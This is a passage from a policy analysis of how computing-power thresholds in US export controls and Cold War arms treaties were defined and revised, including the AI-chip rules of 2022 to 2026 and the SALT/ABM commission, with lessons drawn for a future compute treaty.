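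Another option was to include the speed of memory or of the connections between processors. The auditors had faulted CTP for ignoring memory retrieval times and interconnection methods. Officials decided against a more elaborate formula because, according to the Federal Register notice, all the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

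Some critics wanted to control something other than the computer. One proposal was to restrict the network equipment that joins computers into clusters, but other countries sold such equipment cheaply. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, preferred controls on software. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, concluded that no single measure was adequate and that the hardware controls should end. In January 2001, President Clinton also favoured ending them, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

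Officials thus chose a formula that was easy to apply over one that described performance more fully. The weights of 0.9 and 0.3 partly make up for this by adjusting for the better real performance of vector machines without anyone having to measure it. A treaty could similarly assign one weight to AI training chips and a lower one to chips that can only do inference.

The disadvantage is that the rating then depends on the definition of a vector processor. Under APP, a vector processor must have at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small stores inside the processor) of at least 64 elements each. Shortening the registers to 63 elements would cut the processor's rating by two-thirds, even if it worked almost as well. A company might not redesign a processor just to avoid a licence, but a government could gain much more by doing so under a treaty that capped its total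 capacity.

### How officials translated the old thresholds

US regulations contained many thresholds in MTOPS, and officials had to restate each one in weighted teraflops (WT). For the most important thresholds, they set new limits instead of converting the old ones. When they set the 0.75 WT level, they considered benchmarks from the Defense and Energy Departments and that some of the world's fastest computers were already clusters of ordinary processors in China.

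US regulators used reference chips to convert thresholds that had no Wassenaar equivalent. For each one, they looked for a chip whose CTP equalled the old threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. The lowest threshold, 6 MTOPS, was close to the performance of the Intel 386, an early personal computer processor. The 386's APP rounded up to 0.00001 WT, which became the new threshold.

| Old level (MTOPS) | New level (WT) | An example of its use |
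|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00001 | anti-terrorism controls on computers |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | licensing policy for North Korea |
| 6,500 | 0.0015 | computers taken temporarily to Sudan |
| 12,000 | 0.003 | computers for US persons in Libya |
| 28,000 | 0.002 | foreign-made computers with US content going to Cuba, Iran and similar destinations |
| 190,000 | 0.75 | complete computers |
| 190,000 | 0.1 | technology for developing and producing computers |

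No single ratio converts the old levels to the new ones. The old 28,000 level was more than twice the 12,000 level, but its replacement is a third lower than the replacement for 12,000. Reference chips with different mixes of short and 64-bit performance, or a mistake, could explain this reversal. The 190,000 level was replaced by two numbers because Wassenaar members wanted a stricter limit on the technology for making computers than on the computers themselves.

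Officials also found an overlooked exemption for certain computers up to 500 MTOPS. It had stayed in the regulations after the general control level rose to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998. By 2006 it no longer applied to any controlled computers, so they deleted it. CTP remained in the rules for some electronic components, which meant exporters had to use both formulas.

### What changes when the parties are rivals

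The switch to APP was easy to accept because it loosened the main control. Every computer at or below 190,000 MTOPS was also below 0.75 WT, and so were some faster ones. The Commerce Department expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90%, although that meant only six fewer applications in six months. Even so, the new rule came more than ten years after the study that called MTOPS a poor benchmark.

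The countries that bought the computers had little say in the US formula. China, for example, could not block a change to it or demand a different reference chip. The US government could also interpret its own law generously. The 1997 Act allowed the President to set a new level of "composite theoretical performance", and President Bush used that procedure to set a level under a different formula. A rival government could reasonably object that the power to change the level does not include the power to change the formula. A compute treaty should therefore have separate provisions for each.

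Foreign competition also gave export officials a reason to raise thresholds, but treaty parties may not share that reason. Once foreign companies sold a comparable computer, a US licence requirement cost American companies sales but did little to stop buyers from getting one. Under a treaty meant to restrain AI development, a powerful chip's wide availability could be a reason to monitor it more closely. If the parties raised the threshold whenever a faster product became common, the limit would soon restrain very little.

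Translation by reference chip would be harder still to agree on. Suppose a treaty limits unmonitored clusters to 16,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, and the parties then decide to switch to TPP. The limit allows four Nvidia Rubins or 32 Huawei Ascend 950DTs. To keep it "the same", negotiators could calculate the TPP of the largest permitted cluster of either chip, which is 4 × 140,000 for the Rubin and 32 × 7,776 for the Ascend:

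| Reference chip | New limit in TPP | Rubins allowed | Ascend 950DTs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 560,000 | 4 | 72 |
| Ascend 950DT | 248,832 | 1 | 32 |

If Rubin is the reference chip, owners of Huawei's Ascend chips could more than double their unmonitored clusters, while using the Ascend as the reference would cut the number of Rubins allowed in an unmonitored cluster by three-quarters. Both conversions follow the method US officials used in 2006, and each keeps the limit unchanged for only one country's chip. The parties could name the reference chip when they sign the treaty, before they know which new formula they will need, but that chip may be obsolete by the time they use it.

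## How have the thresholds for AI chips been revised since 2022?

Between October 2022 and January 2026, US officials changed what they measure in an AI chip three times but kept their main limit on arithmetic at a TPP of 4,800. Earlier, when the controls used MTOPS, officials kept one formula and raised its threshold almost a thousandfold. Two of the three recent changes came after Nvidia designed accelerators for the Chinese market to fall just outside the existing rule.

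| Date | What officials measured | Level | What prompted it | Time since last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | arithmetic speed × bit length, together with interconnect bandwidth | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | A100 and H100 | – |
| October 2023 | TPP, alone or with performance density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | A800 and H800 | 12 months |
| April 2025 | memory bandwidth and input–output bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s, 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s combined | H20 | 18 months |
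| January 2026 | TPP together with memory bandwidth | easier licensing below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | H200 and AMD's MI325X | 9 months |
| November 2026 | total TPP that a data centre provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries | 12,000,000 | rented computing | 10 months |

### October 2022: two conditions at once

The restrictions began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule meant to keep advanced computing from China's military.

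From 21 October 2022, a chip needed a US licence for export to China if it met two conditions, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

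Nvidia's A100 was almost exactly at both limits. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the main server version of each chip. The 2023 rules added performance density, shown in the last column.

| Nvidia accelerator | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | 19.4 |
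| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the interconnect. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023 and needed no licence, even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

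Drafters can avoid this by applying a rule to any chip that meets either condition. A designer then has to give up both features to escape the rule, not just the one that matters less to customers.

### October 2023: performance density

By 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. The change restricted the A800 and the H800.

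Officials also expected buyers to switch to larger numbers of smaller chips, so they added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching cheap silicon from an older process. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

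The strictest tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and also chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered data-centre chips that met one of two descriptions:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China if they notified the bureau first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

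Suppose a company divided the A100 design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density of 6.04, so it would still be in the strictest tier. With four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,248, below the 1,600 floor, and would fall outside that tier. A treaty that adds up the TPP of chips would need a density test only if it left small chips out of the count, because otherwise four quarter-size chips count as much as one whole chip.

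A fixed density limit also covers more chips over time, since each manufacturing generation fits more arithmetic into a square millimetre. To avoid restricting more consumer chips, the bureau exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. Such an exemption would be risky in a treaty, because a government could have its manufacturers change how they market a chip.

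The bureau also clarified how to count operations, because companies had complained that the term had no consistent meaning in the industry. If a company counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two, the A100 would score 2,496 and appear to be well below the limit. Officials considered publishing a guide to the old formula, but after consulting their technical advisers they rewrote it as TPP, which explicitly counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

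One commenter had asked how to calculate the interconnect rate. The bureau replied that it was keeping the limit on that rate, although the new control paragraphs do not include it. If a treaty's official commentary contradicted its text in this way, each party could cite whichever version suited it.

The bureau generally gave companies 30 days before the new rule took effect. It explained that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Congress imposed waiting periods in the 1990s to slow the loosening of controls, so those periods did not carry this risk.

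### April 2025: memory bandwidth

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit below the 2023 limits. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which it would have entered the lower tier. Its density was low because Nvidia used an 814-square-millimetre die, as large as the H100's, and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity.

The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more bandwidth than the H100 has. If a chip must read 40 GB of model parameters for each token it produces, the H20 can produce at most 100 tokens a second for a single user and the H100 at most about 84, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP. The H20 is far weaker for training, which depends more on arithmetic.

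On 9 April 2025, US officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. They did not publish a rule, and the thresholds became known when Intel explained the requirement to its Chinese customers: 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, or 1,700 GB/s for both together. The combined limit prevents a designer from building a chip just below both separate limits.

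Nvidia's next card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, reportedly had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. That summer the US government agreed to license H20 exports after all, in return for a share of the revenue.

Nvidia adapted much faster than the government did. It offered the A800 within about a month of the first rule, but officials took a year to restrict it. The H20 had been on the market for more than a year before the government required a licence for it. These delays occurred even though the US government could change its rules without anyone else's agreement. Treaty parties would first have to agree that a chip exploited a gap in the metric, and the party that made the chip would have reason to deny it.

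### January 2026: a higher limit and a laboratory test

The next revision loosened the controls. Officials had generally presumed that they would refuse licences for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and are exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exporters still need a licence because the control list did not change.

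The rule's two examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so officials seem to have set the limits just above its specifications. Blackwell, with a TPP of 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

Officials also made it harder to profit from designing a chip to fit the new limits. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its export allowance is zero. This works because American buyers have no reason to prefer a weakened chip. A treaty that capped each country's total would give them a reason, because a low-rated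 chip would use up less of the national allowance.

For the laboratory test, the exporter states in the licence application the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The exporter must also explain any change in the model's specifications since it was launched or previously shipped.

An independent laboratory reviews each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip. It must confirm that the TPP, both bandwidths and the memory capacity are at or below the figures in the application. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to the bureau.

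The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China or another embargoed country may control it, and it may not own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export except through its fee. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find a replacement.

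The requirement to explain changes would be useful in a treaty, because chips sold under one name, such as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, can differ in speed. Makers would have to explain such differences before a new version could use the old rating.

The rule does not fix a sample size. If a maker misstated the speed of an entire model, a competent test of one chip could reveal it. Finding a few faster chips hidden in a large batch is much harder. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar problem for chips with built-in security processors. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, and a cheater has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is:

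1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%

The definitions prevent a designer from hiding memory bandwidth by moving the memory elsewhere. "Total DRAM bandwidth" covers DRAM, the working memory that makers put on separate chips, both inside and outside the chip's package. If a chip reaches memory over a link that does not count as interconnect, that link's bandwidth counts toward memory bandwidth.

Even so, memory on the same die as the arithmetic units is usually not DRAM, so the limit would miss most of the bandwidth of a chip like the Groq 3. Interconnect bandwidth also excludes connections between chips in the same package. A designer could therefore put more chips in each package, and the laboratory would still correctly certify a low interconnect figure.

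### November 2026: the total in a data centre

Later in 2026, the bureau shifted its focus from the chips to who uses them. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described guidance confirming that exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. Chinese companies could still rent computing from foreign data centres, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on this.

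Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This threshold equals about 758 H100s or 85 Rubins. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the export. Data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days to get a licence.

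An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also used a total. One of its exceptions allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to each recipient, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed most of it.

These totals are closer than single-chip limits to what a treaty would need. The framework's allowance would have covered 1,700 H100s or 192 Rubins, so officials would not have had to revise it when Rubin came out. But such a total still does not reflect differences in memory bandwidth, because TPP does not measure it.

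### Smuggling and the 2023 definition

Many Chinese companies sought the restricted chips, which suggests that the 2023 definition covered the right ones. Otherwise, the companies could have bought good substitutes. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that racks of Blackwell Ultra chips were selling for $2.8 million on the black market in November 2026. Nvidia was also imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad.

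The US government was also worried about diversion. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials saw a higher risk of chips being passed on from there. He also mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says that some of the chips involved may have gone to China.

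This is good evidence that the restricted chips were hard to replace, but weaker evidence that the 2023 definition caused a shift to smuggling. When the bureau wrote that definition, it already cited reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Officials had also added the bandwidth limits by late 2026, so black-market prices cannot show how well the 2023 definition would have worked alone.

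The H20 is the clearest evidence against that definition, because Nvidia legally sold it to China even though it was better than the H100 at some inference work. The definition seems to have worked reasonably well for training but badly for inference that depends on memory bandwidth.

Aarne and Petrie argue that technical thresholds are feasible, though always imperfect, and that the parties should monitor and renegotiate them. They also expect that an agreement could still govern the most powerful models even if some computing power escaped oversight. The US experience supports their view of thresholds if the gaps stay small. The gap that allowed the H800 was large, since the chip had all the arithmetic speed of the H100. A treaty that took years to correct a similar mistake could lose much of its effect in the meantime.

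## How did the SALT and ABM treaties deal with weapons they had not foreseen?

The arms treaties of the 1970s are a closer model for a compute treaty than US chip export rules are, because the United States could rewrite its export rules alone but needed the agreement of its main rival, the Soviet Union, to change the treaties. The negotiators expected both countries to keep developing weapons, and they created a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), to handle questions the treaties left open. The SCC settled narrow questions of fact and procedure, mostly in one to four years, but made little progress when the answer would have required one side to give up a weapon it wanted.

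The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for such missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, set broader limits but never came into force.

### What the commission could do

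Article XIII of the ABM Treaty allowed the SCC to discuss compliance, ambiguous situations, changes in the strategic situation, amendments and further limits on weapons. It also required the SCC to agree on procedures for dismantling equipment. The full list is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing with the first two US commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim.

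The commission first met in May 1973. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The regulations contained no voting rule, but with only two members, nothing could pass unless both agreed. The US commissioner worked from instructions approved by the President.

The SCC therefore could not bind a government against its will, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that it could not impose sanctions either. But a document drafted there bound both governments once they had signed it. Graybeal told the senators that the dismantling procedures had the same legal force as any other international agreement.

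The commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners consented. Both Americans thought this made the discussions franker. Officials could ask about a suspicious building or test before anyone had publicly called it a violation.

### Routine work

Buchheim said the commission spent by far the largest part of its time on implementation and only a small part on accusations. Early on, it produced dismantling procedures, which took effect in July 1974. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union to put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it retired older launchers, but did not specify what retiring one involved. US officials wanted a launcher to count as dismantled only if restoring it would take longer than building a new one. The commission turned this principle into a detailed list of actions, to be completed within four months of the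 new submarine's first sea trial. Graybeal estimated that the United States got about 80% of what it had asked for.

By early 1976 the Soviet Union had missed the deadline for 41 launchers. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans raised it. They promised to finish by 1 June and to start no more sea trials of such submarines until then. According to a State Department report printed with the hearing, they kept both promises, although the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the work had dragged on until October. A CIA official told the senators that there was no evidence of more working launchers than the agreement allowed.

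SALT II would have added a shared database, which the parties would have updated at every session by reporting changes in ten categories, such as fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, launchers for missiles with several warheads, and heavy bombers. The treaty never came into force, so this requirement never took effect.

SALT II also left the SCC to agree on criteria for which future aircraft counted as heavy bombers. Graybeal said that US officials had found this difficult even among themselves and had not yet tried it with the Soviets. He advised negotiators against "solving" a problem by writing that the SCC would work it out. Drafters of a compute treaty would be doing the same if they left a commission to work out the formula for unfamiliar chips.

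### A missile that fitted no agreed definition

The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". US negotiators had proposed a limit of about 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of the SS-11, a Soviet light missile, but the Soviets refused. Graybeal believed they already knew that the SS-11's successor, the SS-19, would be larger. On the last day of the talks, the US delegation declared on its own that it would treat any missile significantly larger than existing light ones as heavy.

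The Soviet Union began testing the SS-19 in April 1973 and later deployed it. US officials raised the missile in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in early 1975 but accepted that it broke no agreed rule. The commission left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who set the boundary between light and heavy missiles at the weight of the SS-19. US officials seem to have set a limit to match an existing product in the same way in January 2026, using AMD's MI325X.

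A government that knows its next chip will be unusual has the same incentive to keep a definition vague. If the parties sign without a clear definition, whoever builds the chip first can negotiate its status after it is already built.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty did not limit defences against aircraft, but it prohibited testing them "in an ABM mode" to stop either country from turning them into missile defences. The treaty did not define this phrase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records examples that the US delegation gave in April 1972. A radar would count as tested in an ABM mode if it took measurements of a target re-entering the atmosphere like a long-range missile. The delegation exempted radars used for safety or for taking measurements at test ranges.

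In 1973 and 1974, US intelligence saw signs that the Soviets were using the radar of the SA-5 air-defence system to track long-range missiles. The Soviets might have been upgrading the system or only measuring the missiles' flight. When the US raised the issue in 1975, they replied that the ABM Treaty did not limit radars used for measurement. The activity stopped soon afterwards, but Graybeal conceded that the American exemption for such radars may have hurt the US case.

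The commissioners initialled an agreed definition on 1 November 1978. US officials kept it secret for many years, but quoted parts of it in their instructions for an August 1988 review of the treaty, published as *National Security Decision Directive 313* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The definition had three main parts:

- An interceptor missile had been tested in an ABM mode if it had tried to hit a long-range missile, or a target that flew like one.
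- A radar had been tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it had tracked such a target together with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. Radars built and used only for measurement were exempt.
- If a type of radar had ever been tested in an ABM mode, neither party could deploy that type outside the permitted areas, for any purpose.

The commissioners limited the exemption in matching statements on the same day. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) restricted the most powerful measurement radars to ABM test ranges.

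Under the rule about types, the purpose of a piece of equipment did not matter. In December 1987, US officials visited a site near Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, and saw radars of two types that the Soviets had tested in an ABM mode elsewhere. The equipment was not operational, but the United States still considered its deployment a violation because of those earlier tests. A compute treaty could use the same approach for chips sold as suitable only for inference. Once anyone had trained a large model on a chip type, every chip of that type would count as a training chip.

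Even the 1978 definition left gaps. In a common understanding, the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) added that neither party would launch long-range missiles towards an ABM test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. In 1988, 16 years after the ABM Treaty was signed, the parties still disagreed about what should count as a test. US officials were complaining about two combinations that the understanding did not cover: running ABM radars during launches of air-defence missiles, and running both kinds of radar with nothing in the air.

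Graybeal had argued against defining the phrase with numbers, because a precise limit would encourage the other side to design around it. Nvidia's A800, designed around the first US chip rule, supports his point. But a chip rating has to be a number, so a compute treaty could follow his advice only in part, for example by adding a general ban on designing chips to evade the formula.

### "Other physical principles"

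The negotiators of 1972 thought lasers or other new technologies might one day replace interceptor missiles and radars. Under Agreed Statement D, if either country created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", the two countries would discuss specific limits on them in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), and any limits would have to be agreed as treaty amendments.

This provision became important after President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence, in 1983. In October 1985 his administration adopted a new reading of the treaty, and The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* set out the disputed passages. The question was whether Article V, which banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, applied to new technologies.

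Under the restrictive reading, Article V covered every technology, so the United States could not test an anti-missile laser in space. A ban on space-based defences would achieve little if it exempted the technologies best suited to space.

On the broad reading, Article V covered only the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars named in the treaty's definition of an ABM system. Newer technologies therefore fell only under Agreed Statement D, which the US interpreted in its 1988 instructions as banning deployment but not development or testing. Supporters could argue that the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about new technologies if the main text already covered them. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the treaty text "at best ambiguous" and argued that the broad reading was, if anything, more reasonable.

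The promised discussion did not settle the matter. For the 1988 review, the US government told its delegates to say as little as possible about the Strategic Defense Initiative and to refer questions about future plans to other negotiations. The delegates were to ask Washington for guidance if the Soviets mentioned "other physical principles" in connection with one US interceptor test.

Agreed Statement D lacked a clear rule for the period before the parties reached agreement. If a compute treaty only required the parties to discuss chips with no agreed rating, one party could install thousands of them during the discussions.

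### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Large radars take years to build, so the negotiators treated them as the best early sign of a nationwide missile defence. They measured a radar's "potential" with a simple formula:

potential = average emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

Agreed Statement F set a threshold of three million watt-square-metres, which a 30,000-watt radar with a 100-square-metre antenna would just reach. The parties could deploy phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) above this threshold only at permitted ABM sites and test ranges, or for early warning, tracking objects in space, or verifying treaties. New early-warning radars had to be on each country's periphery and face outward.

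In July 1983 the United States began to question a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. US officials thought it was for early warning, which would make its location illegal. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. The formula could not settle the dispute, because a space-tracking radar was legal at any power.

Their best evidence came from where the Soviets had built the radar and how they had aimed it. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. Its antenna also pointed towards the horizon, where incoming missiles would first appear. This was a poor angle for tracking satellites.

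The Soviets had proposed classifying radars by their technical parameters. In 1988 the US delegation had instructions to refuse, according to *Foreign Relations of the United States*. US officials argued that features visible to satellites could not reliably distinguish an ABM radar from an early-warning radar, and that judging a radar required considering the systems around it.

The refusal also suited US interests. The Soviets objected to new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, and Washington told its delegates not to compare the parameters of two other American radars. Still, the technical argument was reasonable, because two radars can have the same power and antenna area but different uses, just as two accelerators with the same TPP can differ greatly in their value for training. The Krasnoyarsk radar's location and direction were more informative than its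 power. For chips, the nearest equivalents are the data centre that houses them and the network that connects them.

The US demanded that the Soviets demolish the radar's buildings and blow up the foundations. By August 1988, five years after the first complaint, construction had slowed but the two sides had not settled the dispute. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. By then, relations between the two countries had improved greatly.

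### Separating theatre from strategic missile defence

The ABM Treaty limited defences against "strategic" missiles but did not define "strategic". In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union counted as strategic a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s both countries had retired their older short-range submarine missiles, while China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Defences against regional missiles, called theatre missile defences, could therefore fall under the treaty even though it was not meant to limit them.

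The United States wanted to develop such defences, but Russia feared they might also work against its long-range missiles. The two countries began negotiating a boundary in late 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* gives their opening proposals, and the agreements of September 1997 set the final limits.

| | First US proposal | Russian counterproposal | 1997: slower interceptors | 1997: faster interceptors |
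|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted target | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest permitted target range | no limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptor speed | no limit | at most 3 km/s | at most 3 km/s | above 3 km/s |
| Is a system within these limits exempt from the treaty? | yes | yes | yes | each country judges its own |

Each side preferred the numbers that favoured its own forces. The American figure of 5 km/s was just high enough to allow tests against targets like the Chinese missile, whose top speed was about the same, and well below the 7 km/s or more of modern long-range missiles. Russia's interceptor limit of 3 km/s would have allowed the US Army's planned 2.8 km/s system but ruled out two Navy designs at 4 to 4.8 km/s.

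The countries also disagreed about what to measure. The US wanted to count only abilities a system had shown in tests. Russia replied that an interceptor might work against its missiles even if nobody had tested it against them. A similar disagreement could arise over whether to rate a chip by its specifications or its measured performance.

By November 1995 the two sides had agreed on the slower interceptors by treating 3 km/s as the dividing line between slower and faster systems instead of as a limit. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) automatically cleared any system that stayed within all three limits in its tests. Talks on the faster interceptors were deadlocked until March 1997, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki to apply the same target limits to these systems and to ban basing them in space (Weekly Compilation of Presidential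 Documents, 1997).

The SCC completed the texts in August, and the parties signed them on 26 September 1997. Part of the dispute remained, because the Clinton administration held that each country could decide for itself whether a faster system complied, while some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree.

The negotiations took almost four years, about as long as Nvidia took to get from the H100 to Rubin, and the agreements never took effect. The parties had tied them to a memorandum that named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Many members of Congress wanted to end the treaty and opposed the memorandum because it would help preserve it. The Senate secured a promise that it could vote on the memorandum.

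President Clinton planned to submit all the texts to the Senate after the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty on reducing nuclear weapons. The parliament did not approve it until April 2000. By then the administration was seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty and had still not sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the US left in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

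A compute treaty could avoid this problem by letting technical revisions take effect without a new ratification. Legislators would probably accept that only for changes they considered minor, which would exclude a change to the boundary that determines which weapons a country may build.

### How well the commission worked

Graybeal and Buchheim both told the Senate in 1979 that the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) had been effective. Buchheim wrote that in every case the US had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had removed the concern. Both men were judging their own work. The outcomes up to 1979 largely support them, but later cases went worse.

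| Case | What the parties had to settle | Mainly technical or political? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos, seen in 1973 | whether they would hold missiles or control equipment | technical | US accepted in 1977 that they were control facilities |
| Covers over US missile silos | whether they blocked the view of Soviet satellites | technical | US made them smaller in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
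| SA-5 radar | what counted as an ABM test | technical | activity stopped; definition agreed in 1978 |
| SS-19 | whether the Soviets could keep a larger missile | political | they kept it; SALT II set the boundary at its size |
| Other physical principles | whether the US could test new defences in space | political | unresolved in the 1988 review |
| Krasnoyarsk | what the radar was for, and whether it had to go | political by 1988 | Soviets admitted the violation in 1989 |
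| Theatre missile defence | which US systems the treaty would limit | both | signed in 1997; never in force |

The technical cases ended better, but most of them date from the 1970s, when U.S.-Soviet relations were warmer. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the SCC from 1981 to 1985, and public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. The political climate could therefore explain the difference just as well as the type of question does.

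The June 1985 understanding suggests that agreement also depended on the type of question. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that the commission completed two agreements that spring. One was the rule about air-defence equipment at test ranges, a narrow matter that required neither side to give up a weapon. The parties agreed on it while they were deadlocked over Krasnoyarsk.

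Rating a new chip could easily become a political question. Measuring the chip's speed is technical, but choosing between FP16 speed and TPP would shift the balance between American and Chinese chips, so that choice resembles the argument over interceptor speeds. A commission like the SCC would probably do well at checking specifications and closing small gaps in definitions, but much worse at choosing the formula.

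Critics complained instead that the process was too gentle on violations. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had repeatedly and flagrantly broken their treaties. Senator John Glenn feared that no president would want to raise a major violation soon after persuading the Senate to approve SALT II. Graybeal disagreed because he thought an agreement would not survive if doubts about it were left unresolved.

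Up to 1979, the US raised eight issues in the commission, including some it considered militarily insignificant, such as an inaccurate Soviet report on dismantled test launchers. The record for that period doesn't show that the US hid violations from the commission, but it was often slow to raise them. US intelligence noticed both the SA-5 tests and the new silos in 1973, but the first session on compliance was in early 1975.

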